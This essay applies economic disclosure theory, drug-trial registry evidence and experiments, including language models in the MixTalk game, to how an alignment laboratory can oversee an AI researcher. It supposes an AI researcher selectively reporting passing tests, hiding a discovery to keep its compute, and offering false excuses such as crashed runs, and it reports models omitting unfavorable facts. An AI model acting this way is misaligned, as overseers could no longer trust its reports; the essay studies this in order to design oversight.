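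A disclosure cost does not always lead to hiding, though economists often say it does. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) prove in *Random Disclosure Costs* that, when the lowest possible value is 0, full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if proving a value never costs more than the value itself. A fixed cost of 0.1 fails this test because it is more than a quality of 0.05 is worth. If the cost is instead a fifth of the quality, the best researcher in any silent group, with quality T, would keep 0.8T by disclosing but get only T/2 by staying silent, so they disclose. The next best researcher then faces the same choice, and so on until no one stays silent.

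Even a fixed cost of disclosure may not lead to hiding if outcomes can be extremely bad. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example using the Laplace distribution, which makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution does and has no worst value. Anyone with a below-average value is exactly one unit better than the average of everyone worse. If disclosure costs less than one unit, no one hides in equilibrium, because the penalty for being mistaken for someone worse always exceeds the cost. A researcher whose method is merely useless might therefore pay to prove it if the laboratory would otherwise suspect that the method was dangerous.

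Bertomeu and colleagues also treat having no evidence as a cost. In Dye's model, disclosure in effect costs nothing with probability p and an infinite amount otherwise. They show that full disclosure is possible even then if senders can visibly waste money. A sender with no evidence spends an amount equal to the average value, and no one with a worse finding can profit by doing the same. This works in theory, but it leaves the sender who has no evidence with no net gain.

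Disclosure costs can still do harm despite these results. The same game can have both a full-disclosure and a partial-disclosure equilibrium, and Bertomeu and colleagues argue that partial disclosure is then more plausible. Silent senders could propose a more favorable reading of their silence, and the receiver would have reason to accept it because exactly those senders who would benefit from it would adopt it. They also fit their model to 19,060 annual observations of companies' earnings forecasts. Managers often disclosed bad news, which models with one fixed threshold rule out, and the estimated disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely.

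The fixed-cost case is probably the closer fit for the AI researcher if the AI has to use its own computing budget for verification. Retraining a model to check a small improvement takes about as long as retraining it to check a large one, so small improvements are the most likely to go unreported.

### When the decision is yes or no

The add-on example showed that a seller may have no reason to prove exactly how good a product is when the buyer has only a few options. Titova (2022), an earlier, single-author version of *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, gives a more extreme example. A prosecutor knows how guilty a defendant is, from 0 to 100 percent, with every level equally likely. The judge wants to convict only defendants who are at least 70 percent guilty, and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. The prosecutor always wants a conviction.

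The prosecutor can say "at least 40 percent guilty" whenever this is true. Exactly half of the defendants in that group meet the judge's bar, so the judge is willing to convict them all. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, although only 30 percent meet the bar, and the prosecutor never makes a false statement.

For yes-or-no decisions, Titova proves that a set of states in which the receiver says yes can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the set must include every state in which the receiver would say yes if it knew the truth, because the sender could prove those states. Second, saying yes across the whole set must leave the receiver no worse off on average than saying no. These conditions allow the receiver to say yes in some bad cases.

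With three options, bad products can be treated better than mediocre ones. In an example from Shishkin and colleagues, the buyer takes the product alone if its expected quality is between 1/2 and 3/4, and takes it with the add-on if the expected quality is higher. The seller earns half as much from the product alone. In the equilibrium that is best for the seller:

- Products below 1/4 do not sell.
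- Products between 5/16 and 11/16 sell alone.
- Products above 11/16 sell with the add-on, and so do those between 1/4 and 5/16.

So a product of quality 0.3 sells with the add-on, but one of quality 0.6 does not. The group that sells with the add-on has an average quality of exactly 3/4, so the buyer accepts it. The seller of the 0.6 product cannot truthfully claim to belong to that group, and if the seller proved that its quality was 0.6, the buyer would still buy it without the add-on.

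Coarse decisions make hiding possible but not inevitable. A real buyer would probably be suspicious of a seller who said that quality was "either just above 1/4 or above 11/16", and a buyer who followed the skeptical strategy would refuse the add-on.

A laboratory that can only approve or reject the training method might approve it based on a report of "at least 0.4" when the laboratory's real standard is 0.7. The laboratory should ask for proof that the method meets the standard, and treat the method as failing if the report doesn't provide it.

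### When proof leaves the sender no better off

Unraveling can also fail because the receiver takes the whole gain from disclosure, as in Ali and colleagues' example of the shopper and the monopolist. Suppose shoppers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If nobody discloses, the monopolist charges 0.5 and the average shopper gains 1/8, compared with nothing under full disclosure.

Partial disclosure can be better for shoppers than full disclosure or none. Each shopper could prove only which range contains her value: 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4, and so on. The monopolist's best price for each group is the bottom of its range, so everyone buys and the average gain rises to 1/6. If a shopper sends any other message, the monopolist assumes the highest value the message allows and charges that amount, so she has no reason to send one.

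Ali and colleagues find the same problem in political bargaining. A legislator can veto a proposal and keep the current policy, at 0, but her ideal policy is at a higher level, θ. The proposer wants the policy to be as high as possible. If the legislator proves her ideal point, the proposer offers 2θ, and she accepts even though it is no better for her than keeping the current policy, because the two are equally far from her ideal.

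In such settings, almost any result that the sender could produce by committing in advance to a disclosure rule can also arise in equilibrium without commitment. This requires that the sender has nothing to gain from full revelation, that every message has a worst-case type, and that some technical conditions hold. The range of outcomes is so wide that the effect of allowing disclosure is hard to predict. Ali and colleagues find that allowing insurance customers to disclose genetic test results could make them better or worse off, depending on which equilibrium arises.

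Suppose the laboratory gives the AI researcher only as much computing power as its past results show it needs. If the researcher finds a way to test methods with less computing power and wants to keep its current allocation, it has no reason to disclose the discovery. The laboratory could restore the incentive by promising not to cut the allocation, if the researcher believed the promise.

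## When true results are selected from many tests

The silent AI researcher in the last section had at most one finding to hide. A researcher that runs many tests can also choose which results to show. Each reported result may be genuine, and rerunning the test with the same data and settings may give the same score. The report can still mislead, because the meaning of a good result depends on how many other results the researcher could have shown instead.

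### One pass, and an unknown number of tests

Suppose the laboratory thinks a training method is equally likely to work or to be useless. A test passes a working method 80 percent of the time and a useless one 5 percent of the time, and separate tests are independent of each other. If the AI researcher announces a single test, runs it and reports a pass, the chance that the method works is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05) = 94%.

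Now suppose the AI researcher runs 20 tests and reports only that one of them passed. A working method is almost certain to pass at least once. A useless method fails all 20 tests with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so it passes at least once 64 percent of the time. The chance that the method works is then

1 / (1 + 0.64) = 61%.

The full record might be much worse than that. A working method passes 16 of 20 tests on average and a useless one passes 1. If the record shows exactly one pass, the odds that the method is useless are

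(0.05 × 0.95¹⁹) / (0.8 × 0.2¹⁹),

or about 450 billion to one. At least eight passes would be needed for the record to favor the method. Real tests often share flaws, such as a faulty scoring program, so nobody should take odds like these literally, but a single pass in 20 would still count heavily against the method.

If the laboratory knew about all 20 tests, it could assume the worst about the 19 it had not seen. Suppose instead that it thinks the AI researcher is equally likely to have run 1 test or 20. A working method then produces a pass to report 90 percent of the time, on average, and a useless one about 35 percent of the time, so a reported pass gives

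0.9 / (0.9 + 0.35) = 72%.

When an AI researcher has run only one test, its result warrants 94 percent confidence but gets only 72 percent, because the researcher cannot prove that it didn't run another 19.

This calculation assumes that the report has room for only one result. If the AI researcher can show every pass, an honest researcher who ran only one test does even worse. Researchers with a working method and 20 tests will show about 16 passes, so they no longer make a single pass more credible. Those with between two and seven passes will show only one, because a second would reveal that they ran 20 tests and that most of them failed. The credibility of a single pass then falls to 54 percent.

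The laboratory could ask for more passes. A useless method passes three or more of 20 tests only 7.5 percent of the time, so three passes give 93 percent confidence if nobody can run more than 20. But if the AI researcher can run unlimited tests, a useless method will eventually produce however many passes the laboratory requires.

### Working out how much the researcher tested

Testing usually takes time or money, and the receiver may be able to use this to work out how many tests a researcher ran. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) studies a sender who decides at the start how much research to do. The receiver cannot see the amount, but can deduce how much the sender would find worthwhile. A sender who shows fewer results than that appears to be hiding bad ones. In equilibrium, the sender discloses everything, but has to do more research than it would if the receiver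 could see the amount, and is worse off as a result.

Henry finds that a law requiring disclosure can do harm, because the sender would no longer need the extra research to prove its honesty, and that research can benefit society. Henry also identifies cases in which the sender does withhold evidence, which strengthens the argument for a law.

The result depends on the sender fixing the amount of research in advance, but a researcher usually sees one result before deciding whether to run another test. Felgenhauer and Schulte analyze this case in *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014). In their model, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each test gives the right answer with probability p. The sender pays c for each test and gains U if it persuades the receiver. The sender can hide any result and can stop after any test.

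A pass is informative only if the sender would sometimes have given up without one. Each failure makes the sender more pessimistic about the next test, and the sender stops when the chance of passing is too low to justify running it. This happens more often when the claim is false. For tests that are right 7/8 of the time and a receiver whom one pass would persuade, their formulas give the following results.

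| Sender's gain divided by the cost of a test | What the sender does | Chance that the claim is true, given a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Runs no tests | No pass to report |
| 2 to 4.6 | Gives up after one failure | 87.5% |
| 4.6 to 7.1 | Gives up after two failures | 81% |
| 7.1 to 8 | Gives up after three or more failures | 75% or less |
| 8 or more | Tests until it gets a pass | 50% |

Every row shows a genuine pass on the same kind of test, but a pass is weaker evidence when the sender has more to gain. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that this is why a small group of environmentalists can be more persuasive than a big firm with identical evidence.

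The receiver can respond by requiring more passes, which makes the sender give up sooner when tests go badly. If the gain is six times the cost of a test, requiring two passes instead of one raises the chance that the claim is true from 81 to 95 percent, but lowers the sender's chance of succeeding from 61 to 46 percent. If the tests are only slightly better than guessing, however, there may be no requirement that makes the sender start testing and also makes it give up often enough for the passes to persuade the receiver. If tests are free, no number of passes persuades the receiver.

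This is discouraging for a laboratory whose AI researcher can run tests with almost no effort. People's limited time to read results makes matters worse. Felgenhauer and Schulte find that if the receiver can take in only so many results, a sender with enough to gain cannot persuade it at all. They apply the model to economics journals, where computers have made it easier to try different analyses and editors may need to see more of them before believing a finding. The appendix took up about 6 percent of an average *Econometrica* paper in 1985 and 21 percent in 2009.

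The conclusion changes if the sender is rewarded for either answer, as when an editor will publish a convincing paper whether it shows that a claim is true or false. The researcher then argues for whichever answer looks more likely, and Felgenhauer and Schulte find that strong incentives to test are unambiguously good for the editor. A laboratory could give an AI researcher as much credit for showing that a method fails as for showing that it works.

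### Which results the researcher can leave out

In these models, the sender can drop any result. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, instead considers a sender that must report every result from the first test up to a point it chooses, so it can hide only later results. Tests are free, and the sender can design each one as it likes.

In Lou's example, a professor wants a raise, and the dean puts the chance that the professor's research is good at 20 percent. The dean gives a small raise if that estimate reaches 40 percent and a big one if it reaches 80. The professor could choose a lenient test, which good research always passes and bad research passes 3/8 of the time. If the dean takes a pass at face value, the estimate rises to exactly 40 percent.

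But the professor could then secretly run a second test that shows for certain whether the research is good. If it is, the professor would show both results and get the big raise. Otherwise, the professor would show only the first. The dean should therefore treat a pass on the lenient test alone as a sign that the second test went badly, and give no raise.

The professor does best with a stricter test, which bad research passes only 1/16 of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the research is good to 80 percent and earns the big raise, so the professor has no reason to test further. If the dean could see all the testing, the professor would use the lenient test and have a 50 percent chance of a raise. With the stricter test, the chance is 25 percent. (Lou gives 40 percent, but the stated probabilities work out to 25.) The secrecy leaves the professor worse off but gives the dean a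 more reliable test.

Receivers have more reason for doubt if a sender can hide the beginning of a record. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* uses the example of a new hedge fund, which trades with its own money before taking outside investors and then shows them part of its trading record. Investors don't know when the trading began, so they stay skeptical however long a record the fund shows, because there may be earlier losses. For an AI researcher, a log that starts from a known first run removes this particular doubt.

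A sender might also report an announced test faithfully but run others in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, find that the private tests do no harm if the receiver knows exactly how many tests the sender can run. The sender can use the remaining tests on uninformative ones and show every result, which proves that it has hidden nothing. For example, an AI researcher with a known limit of 20 tests could run the one they care about and 19 uninformative ones, then report all 20 results.

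If the receiver does not know the limit, much depends on how convincing the announced test was. In an example from the paper, the receiver takes action 0 if the chance of good news is below 1/3, action 3 if it is above 2/3, and action 2 in between. The sender wants the highest action. Suppose the announced test leaves the chance at 1/2. A sender who can run a decisive second test will do so and show the result only if it is good. If the receiver thinks the sender more likely than not had this option, seeing no second result lowers the chance to below 1/3, and the action falls from 2 to 0. This happens even if the sender had no second test to run.

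If the announced test had instead left the chance at 3/4, the receiver would already be taking the highest action. The sender could gain nothing from another test, so the receiver could accept the first result without discounting it. A laboratory that cannot see private tests therefore has another reason to require a demanding public test.

### When the receiver can check only one fact

If a laboratory has time to examine only one result, it matters who chooses that result. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied a receiver who can check only one fact and looked for the rule most likely to lead to a correct decision.

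Suppose a method is good enough only if it works in both short and long conversations. The four combinations of working and failing are equally likely, and the laboratory can check only one kind of conversation. If the AI researcher chooses which kind, it wins approval whenever the method works in either, and the laboratory makes the wrong decision half the time. If the laboratory chooses at random, it is wrong only a quarter of the time. But if working in either kind of conversation were enough, the laboratory should let the AI researcher choose, and would then never be wrong.

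How the result is chosen matters just as much in the example with 20 tests. A pass picked by the AI researcher gives the laboratory 61 percent confidence. If the laboratory draws one of the 20 results at random and finds a pass, its confidence is 94 percent, the same as for a single announced test. The laboratory has to read only one result, but it needs a complete list to draw from.

### What the drug regulator knew

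Registration provides such a list. Researchers record a test and its analysis plan before they know the result, so nobody can later hide the test's existence. The registry shows readers the evidence endowment, or at least how many results there should be, which skeptical inference requires.

Medicine has the longest experience with this problem. US drug companies must register a trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they intend to use it in an application to sell a drug. They specify their methods in advance and later submit the results and raw data. But doctors mostly learn about trials from journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records with the journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

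The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 went unpublished, 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result, and 3 appeared as not positive. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA judged 51 percent of all the trials positive.

Selection also made the drugs look more effective. Turner and colleagues measured the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations, so that trials could be compared. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's records, so publication inflated it by about a third. The drugs still did better than placebo in the full records, so selection exaggerated a real effect here.

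A doctor who had the FDA's list of trials and counted every unpublished one as a failure would have been right about 22 of 23. But this doctor would still have overestimated the success rate, at 65 percent, because journals presented 11 other trials as positive when their planned main result was not significant. Nine of those articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one. A list of trials cannot reveal this kind of selection, so a registry also needs the analysis plan.

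Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Reports from an AI researcher that hides nothing could become similarly selective if the people or programs that filter its work select for positive findings.

### Whether registration helped

Public registration of trials became much more common after new requirements came in in 2005, and a US law passed in 2007 also required companies to report many results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) followed up the earlier work with 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. For the older drugs, they had accurately reported only about a tenth of the trials that were not positive.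 The inflation of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones.

Registration may not be the only reason reporting improved, since the newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them harder to ignore. Of the 15 negative trials, 8 had an entry in a public registry, and journals accurately reported 6 of those, compared with only 1 of the 7 without an entry. This comparison at best suggests that registration helped, because the numbers are small and 5 of the 7 trials without an entry were of a single drug, vilazodone.

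### Where registries fall short

Registering a trial does not guarantee that its results will be posted. US rules generally give the organizers of a covered trial one year after completion to post results. Dai and colleagues cite research by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, who found that 40.9 percent of 4,209 trials due to report in 2018 and 2019 met the deadline. In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Results were missing for 29.6 percent of the trials the agency had analyzed, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency followed up in October with formal letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex.

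Compliance is better for studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) describes research that found companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and published most of the results.

French figures suggest that readers can't assume missing trial results are bad. If they could, the missing results would matter less. According to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), registries had results within three years for 69 percent of private-sector trials completed in France in 2021, but for only 21 percent of public-sector ones. Public hospitals and universities usually have less to gain than drug companies from hiding a drug's failure, so many of their results are probably missing through neglect, which makes it harder to tell when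 someone is hiding a bad result.

Registries also have gaps in coverage. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the main US registry listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but that the legal requirements did not apply to most of them, including early safety trials and studies that only observe patients. Even a covered trial's results can stay hidden if researchers don't report that it has finished. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work showing that some researchers left completed trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results.

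Late registration is a further weakness, and a more serious one for AI research than for medicine. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that US rules allow registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrolls. This does little harm in a trial that lasts for months. But an AI researcher whose experiments take half an hour could run a thousand of them in 21 days, one after another, and register the best. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to record each run before the run starts, which it can do automatically if it controls the computers.

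A researcher can also test methods in private and register only a final test of those that did well. This is less harmful than it sounds, provided that the final test uses fresh data. Suppose an AI researcher gets at least one pass in 20 private tests of a method, which puts the chance that the method works at 61 percent. If it then registers one more test and that test passes, the chance rises to 96 percent. The private tests do not weaken the registered one, because the AI researcher had to commit to reporting the result before knowing it.

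## Whether real receivers treat silence as bad news

A registry can show that a result is missing, but the omission hurts the sender only if readers treat it as bad news. The assumption that they do underlies both the proof that skepticism forces full disclosure and most of the models in which disclosure is incomplete. Researchers have tested this assumption on laboratory subjects, shoppers and moviegoers, and more recently on language models.

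### Silence in the laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had human subjects play a simple game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest. Withholding would not have helped them against fully skeptical receivers, but many receivers were not skeptical enough. The receivers' stated beliefs, like their actions, suggested too little skepticism, so they seem to have misjudged what silence meant and not merely responded carelessly.

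Senders also predicted how receivers would act, and on average they were right. How much they withheld depended strongly on these predictions. An AI that does research could learn to withhold results without making such predictions, if it were trained on scores from reviewers who overlook missing results.

How a receiver should read silence also depends on whether the sender must follow a reporting rule. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019) studied this with 384 students at New York University. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the guess is red. In the version with hard evidence, the sender can show the color or send an empty message. Before seeing the ball, the sender publicly chooses a rule for what to send in each case.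 After seeing it, the sender may secretly change the rule, but the original still applies with a known probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent.

If the original rule applies only 20 percent of the time, senders should show every red ball, so an empty message should mean the ball is blue. If it always applies, the sender's best rule is to send an empty message for every red ball and half of the blue ones. Empty messages then come equally often from red and blue balls, so the receiver loses nothing by guessing red. In theory, a binding rule therefore leads senders with hard evidence to reveal less, but leads senders under cheap talk to reveal more, because their words aren't credible without one.

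Subjects changed their behavior in both these directions, but by less than the theory predicts. When the rule rarely applied, senders with hard evidence revealed too little. When it usually or always applied, they revealed too much, partly because some chose a rule as if it would not bind them. Many receivers also calculated the odds wrongly, although they responded in the right direction to better information. Hard evidence conveyed more information than talk even when the rule always applied, where the theory predicts no difference.

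This gives a laboratory a reason to write the reporting rules itself. If an AI researcher could choose the rule that binds it, it could choose one that keeps it silent about good methods as well as bad ones, and the laboratory could no longer treat silence as proof of a bad result.

### Guessing the hidden card

Reports usually disclose something strong and leave the reader to estimate what they omit. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) studied this in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, where 192 people at the University of Nottingham played a game based on Glazer and Rubinstein's model of a receiver who can check only one fact.

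The sender gets two cards, each worth between 1 and 9. The hand is good if they add up to at least 11, which happens 44 percent of the time. The sender states both values, truthfully or not, and the receiver sees one of the cards before accepting or rejecting the hand. The receiver earns a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, and the sender earns a point whenever the receiver accepts. The sender chose which card to show in half the sessions, and the receiver chose in the other half.

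When the sender chooses which card to show, the receiver should assume that the visible card is the higher one. If it is a 7, seven of the 13 possible hands are good. If it is a 6, only three of the 11 possible hands are good. The receiver should therefore accept a 7 or higher and reject a 6 or lower, however good the sender says the other card is.

Senders told the truth about fewer than a fifth of bad hands, and those who claimed a good hand showed their higher card 96 percent of the time. Receivers allowed too little for the hidden card being worse. They mostly rejected low cards, but they accepted more than 40 percent of hands in which the sender claimed a good hand and truthfully showed a 6.

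Receivers who could choose a card checked the higher claim 65 percent of the time. They caught a false statement in 30 percent of the hands that senders claimed were good, compared with less than 4 percent when senders chose the card. But they were also more willing to accept a hand after seeing a low card that matched the sender's claim. Overall they made the right decision 78 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent when senders chose, a difference that was not statistically significant. In theory, the best a receiver can do is the same in both versions, and receivers fell short of it by similar amounts.

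### Salad dressings and unreviewed films

Laboratory subjects play for small sums and have little time to learn, so markets are a useful comparison. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) used nutrition labels and supermarket scanner data to study salad dressings before and after US law required labels on most foods. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, but most higher-fat dressings did not.

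Unraveling started but stopped early. Mathios found that unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat, even though makers had a cheap and credible way to distinguish the leaner ones. Once labels became mandatory, sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly.

The fall suggests that shoppers had not assumed the worst about dressings without a label, but it does not show that they had misjudged these dressings on average. A shopper who correctly guessed the average fat content of unlabeled dressings would still have underestimated the fattest ones, and might have stopped buying them after reading the label. Other shoppers may have started to think about fat only when every bottle listed it.

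Studios usually show films to critics before release, but they sometimes withhold one. Films provide a better test because researchers can compare the revenue of all the withheld films with that of reviewed films. If moviegoers judge withheld films correctly on average, those films should earn about as much as reviewed films of the same quality. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 films in *To Review or Not to Review?* and found that the withheld ones earned 10 to 30 percent more.

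Their follow-up, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), covers 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them from critics before release. Critics later gave these films an average score of 30 out of 100, and none scored above 67. On a ten-point scale, fans rated withheld films about half a point lower than reviewed films of comparable quality, which suggests they were disappointed. The withheld films' revenue advantage was also smaller in Mexico, where films usually opened after the US reviews had come out.

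Brown and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people reason only a few steps ahead. Suppose film quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A moviegoer who infers nothing from the lack of reviews expects a withheld film to have an average quality of 50. Someone who reasons one step further realizes that studios would then withhold every film below 50, and expects a quality of 25. Only someone who continued indefinitely would reach 0. This model fit the data better than one in which everyone reasons indefinitely, and moviegoers appeared to take about as many steps as people do in experiments.

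The evidence is limited because studios choose which films to withhold and may pick those that will do unusually well without reviews, such as a terrible film with an excellent trailer. Studios would presumably spend more on marketing such a film, but withheld films with unusually high marketing budgets did worse. Many moviegoers also may not know that a film has no reviews, in which case they are overlooking the silence rather than misreading it. A laboratory could likewise overlook a missing result or misjudge how much it matters, and a list of required results would help only with the first mistake.

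### Language models as receivers

A laboratory might have another AI system do the reading, which it could keep up for longer than a human reviewer. MixTalk, a game between language models designed by Mahmud and colleagues, gives some idea of how such a reader would treat omissions. Each round involves 12 or 24 facts, and the receiver has tools that can check half of them. It can make two to four checks when there are 12 facts and three to eight when there are 24, and each check carries a penalty.

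The sender loses some reward for every fact it states. It earns reward for getting the receiver to estimate some facts accurately and others as high as possible. If a fully reliable check exposes a lie, the sender gets no reward for persuasion in that round. Five language models from 2025 each played both roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing at each game size.

Omission is the total importance, to the sender, of the facts it leaves out. To measure how receivers respond, let w be a fact's importance to the receiver, μ its average value before the sender says anything, and e the receiver's final estimate. Then

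pessimism = Σ w(μ − e), summed over the facts the sender left out.

A receiver that treats every missing fact as average scores 0, and one that reads silence as bad news scores above 0. The third measure is wrongful disbelief, which Mahmud and colleagues call paranoia. It adds up the importance of facts that the sender stated truthfully but the receiver estimated differently.

In the smaller game, the receivers' results were as follows.

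| Receiver | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Overall score | Pessimism | Wrongful disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Apart from rounding, the overall score is accuracy minus a deduction for checks. The models were almost equally accurate, so the ranking mainly reflects the size of that deduction. GPT-4.1 mini came last by a wide margin, but it judged the facts about as well as the top-ranked model, GPT-5 mini.

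All five models were slightly pessimistic about missing facts in the smaller game. In the larger game, senders left out at least half of the facts, weighted by importance, yet pessimism was −0.01 for Kimi K2 Thinking, 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.02 for GPT-4.1 mini. On average, these receivers treated a missing fact as an ordinary one.

This may not have been a mistake. Each statement lowers the sender's payoff, so the sender might leave out a good fact if stating it would gain too little to make up for that. Silence also isn't necessarily bad news when the sender wants the receiver to have an accurate estimate. MixTalk is too complex to solve for an equilibrium, so there is no benchmark for how pessimistic a receiver should be.

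Mahmud and colleagues also tested a variant of the game that is harder to explain away, with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. The receiver saw the truth about every fact the sender stated, which is close to the setting in which skepticism is supposed to force full disclosure. Grok largely stopped fabricating, but it left out unfavorable facts. GPT-5 mini was less pessimistic about missing facts than in the ordinary game, and it was most pessimistic in another variant where it could check nothing. Theory predicts the opposite, because silence is most suspicious when the sender could easily have proved good news. GPT-5 mini's estimates were still most accurate when it could see the truth about the stated facts, so hard evidence helped even though the receiver inferred too little from its absence. This is only one pairing, and newer models may do better.

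Senders were also instructed to give plausible reasons for their omissions, such as privacy or results that were not available yet. An AI researcher could likewise write that a run had crashed. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3 Flash did poorly as a sender because it left out so much that receivers became suspicious. But its explanations were also much less convincing than the other models', and in the larger game it earned slightly more than GPT-4.1 mini despite leaving out more.

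### Whether experience teaches skepticism

Supporters of skepticism can reply that beginners make these mistakes and that practice would correct them. Jin and colleagues provide some support for this, since they found too little skepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A receiver who repeatedly learns what silent senders were hiding has a chance to adjust.

Feedback was less effective in the other two experiments. Burdea and colleagues showed receivers both cards after each of 30 rounds and found only mild signs of learning, mostly in the first few rounds. Lizzeri and colleagues also gave full feedback for 25 rounds, and the departures from theory described above come from the last ten rounds. Receivers may learn more easily that silence is bad news than how much a partly hidden hand is worth.

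Senders learn too, and evidence from the film industry suggests they may learn faster than receivers. Studios withheld about 6 percent of films between 2000 and 2005 and about 18 percent between 2006 and 2009. Brown and colleagues found that withheld films earned only about 6 percent more on their opening weekend in the earlier period, which could have been chance, but 35 percent more in the later one. They suggest studios noticed that withheld films often did well and so withheld more of them, while moviegoers learned more slowly. They acknowledge that the increase may have other explanations.

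An alignment laboratory would get worse feedback than any of these receivers. Moviegoers know whether a film was bad after seeing it, but a laboratory may never find out whether a method against deception works in general. It could create feedback by giving reviewers reports that omit the unfavorable results of methods with known faults, then showing the reviewers what they missed. This would teach them about omissions like the ones in the exercise. The laboratory should keep the reviewers' answers out of the AI researcher's training, or it might learn which omissions reviewers overlook.

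### Fixed rules and excess suspicion

A receiver can also follow a rule without understanding what silence means. Burdea and colleagues calculated how well various rules would have done against the senders in their experiment. When the sender chose the card, the best simple rule was to accept if the sender claimed a good hand and showed a 7 or higher. This rule would have been right 82 percent of the time, while receivers were right 77 percent of the time. When the receiver chose the card, they should have checked the higher claim and accepted only if the sender claimed a good hand and the card was as claimed and at least a 7. That would have raised their success rate from 78 to 85 percent. Both rules would have achieved more than 99 percent of the best possible result against these senders.

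Senders would adapt if they knew the rule. At worst, the receiver would then accept every hand with a card of 7 or higher and reject all the others. This would have been right for 81 percent of the hands in the experiment, which is still better than the receivers did using their own judgment.

Such a rule is easy to find in the card game because everyone knows the possible hands and how likely they are. An alignment laboratory does not know how often AI researchers have bad results to hide, but it can decide in advance which results a report must include and count any missing ones as failures.

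Mahmud and colleagues also gave a Grok 4.1 Fast receiver fixed guidance. For each round of the tournament, they identified the receiver that had scored best against the same sender. They calculated how often these receivers checked each claim and how much they spent on checks, and put both figures in Grok's prompt with a spending limit 25 percent above the average. Grok's score rose by 0.8 percent in the smaller game and 6.5 percent in the larger one. Its largest shortfall from the best receivers against any one sender shrank by 5 percent and 24 percent, respectively.

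Mahmud and colleagues describe this as making receivers more robust to persuasion. But most of the improvement came from Grok spending 3 percent less on checks in the smaller game and 19 percent less in the larger. The guidance covered which stated facts to check and how much to spend, but not how to interpret missing facts. The test also reused the senders' original messages, so senders could not exploit the spending limit.

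In Burdea and colleagues' experiment, whether it was worse for the receiver to be too strict or too lenient depended on who chose the card. When the sender chose it, leniency was worse, since accepting a 6 would have lowered the receiver's success rate from 82 to 77 percent, while requiring an 8 would have lowered it only to 80. When receivers checked the higher claim themselves, strictness was worse, since requiring an 8 would have lowered the rate from 85 to 80 percent, and accepting a 6 only to 83. A receiver who rejected every hand would have been right 56 percent of the time but would have missed all the good ones.

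Language models also lose points when they are too suspicious. In the smaller version of MixTalk, about 40 percent of the claims that GPT-5 mini did not accept as stated were true, weighted by importance. The figure for GPT-4.1 mini was about 12 percent, probably because it checked so much, but the checks lowered its score more than its accuracy raised it. Mahmud and colleagues set the penalty for each check, so the ranking might change if the penalty were smaller. In the earlier example of a training method against deception, retraining a model to check a result is a small burden compared with releasing a deceptive model or discarding a method that works, so the laboratory should check more than MixTalk's scores would reward.

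## What a machine-checked proof establishes

People and language models both struggle to judge what a report omits. A formal proof spares them part of that task, because the checker rejects a proof with a missing step. A formal proof is the closest thing to ideal hard evidence that an AI researcher might produce.

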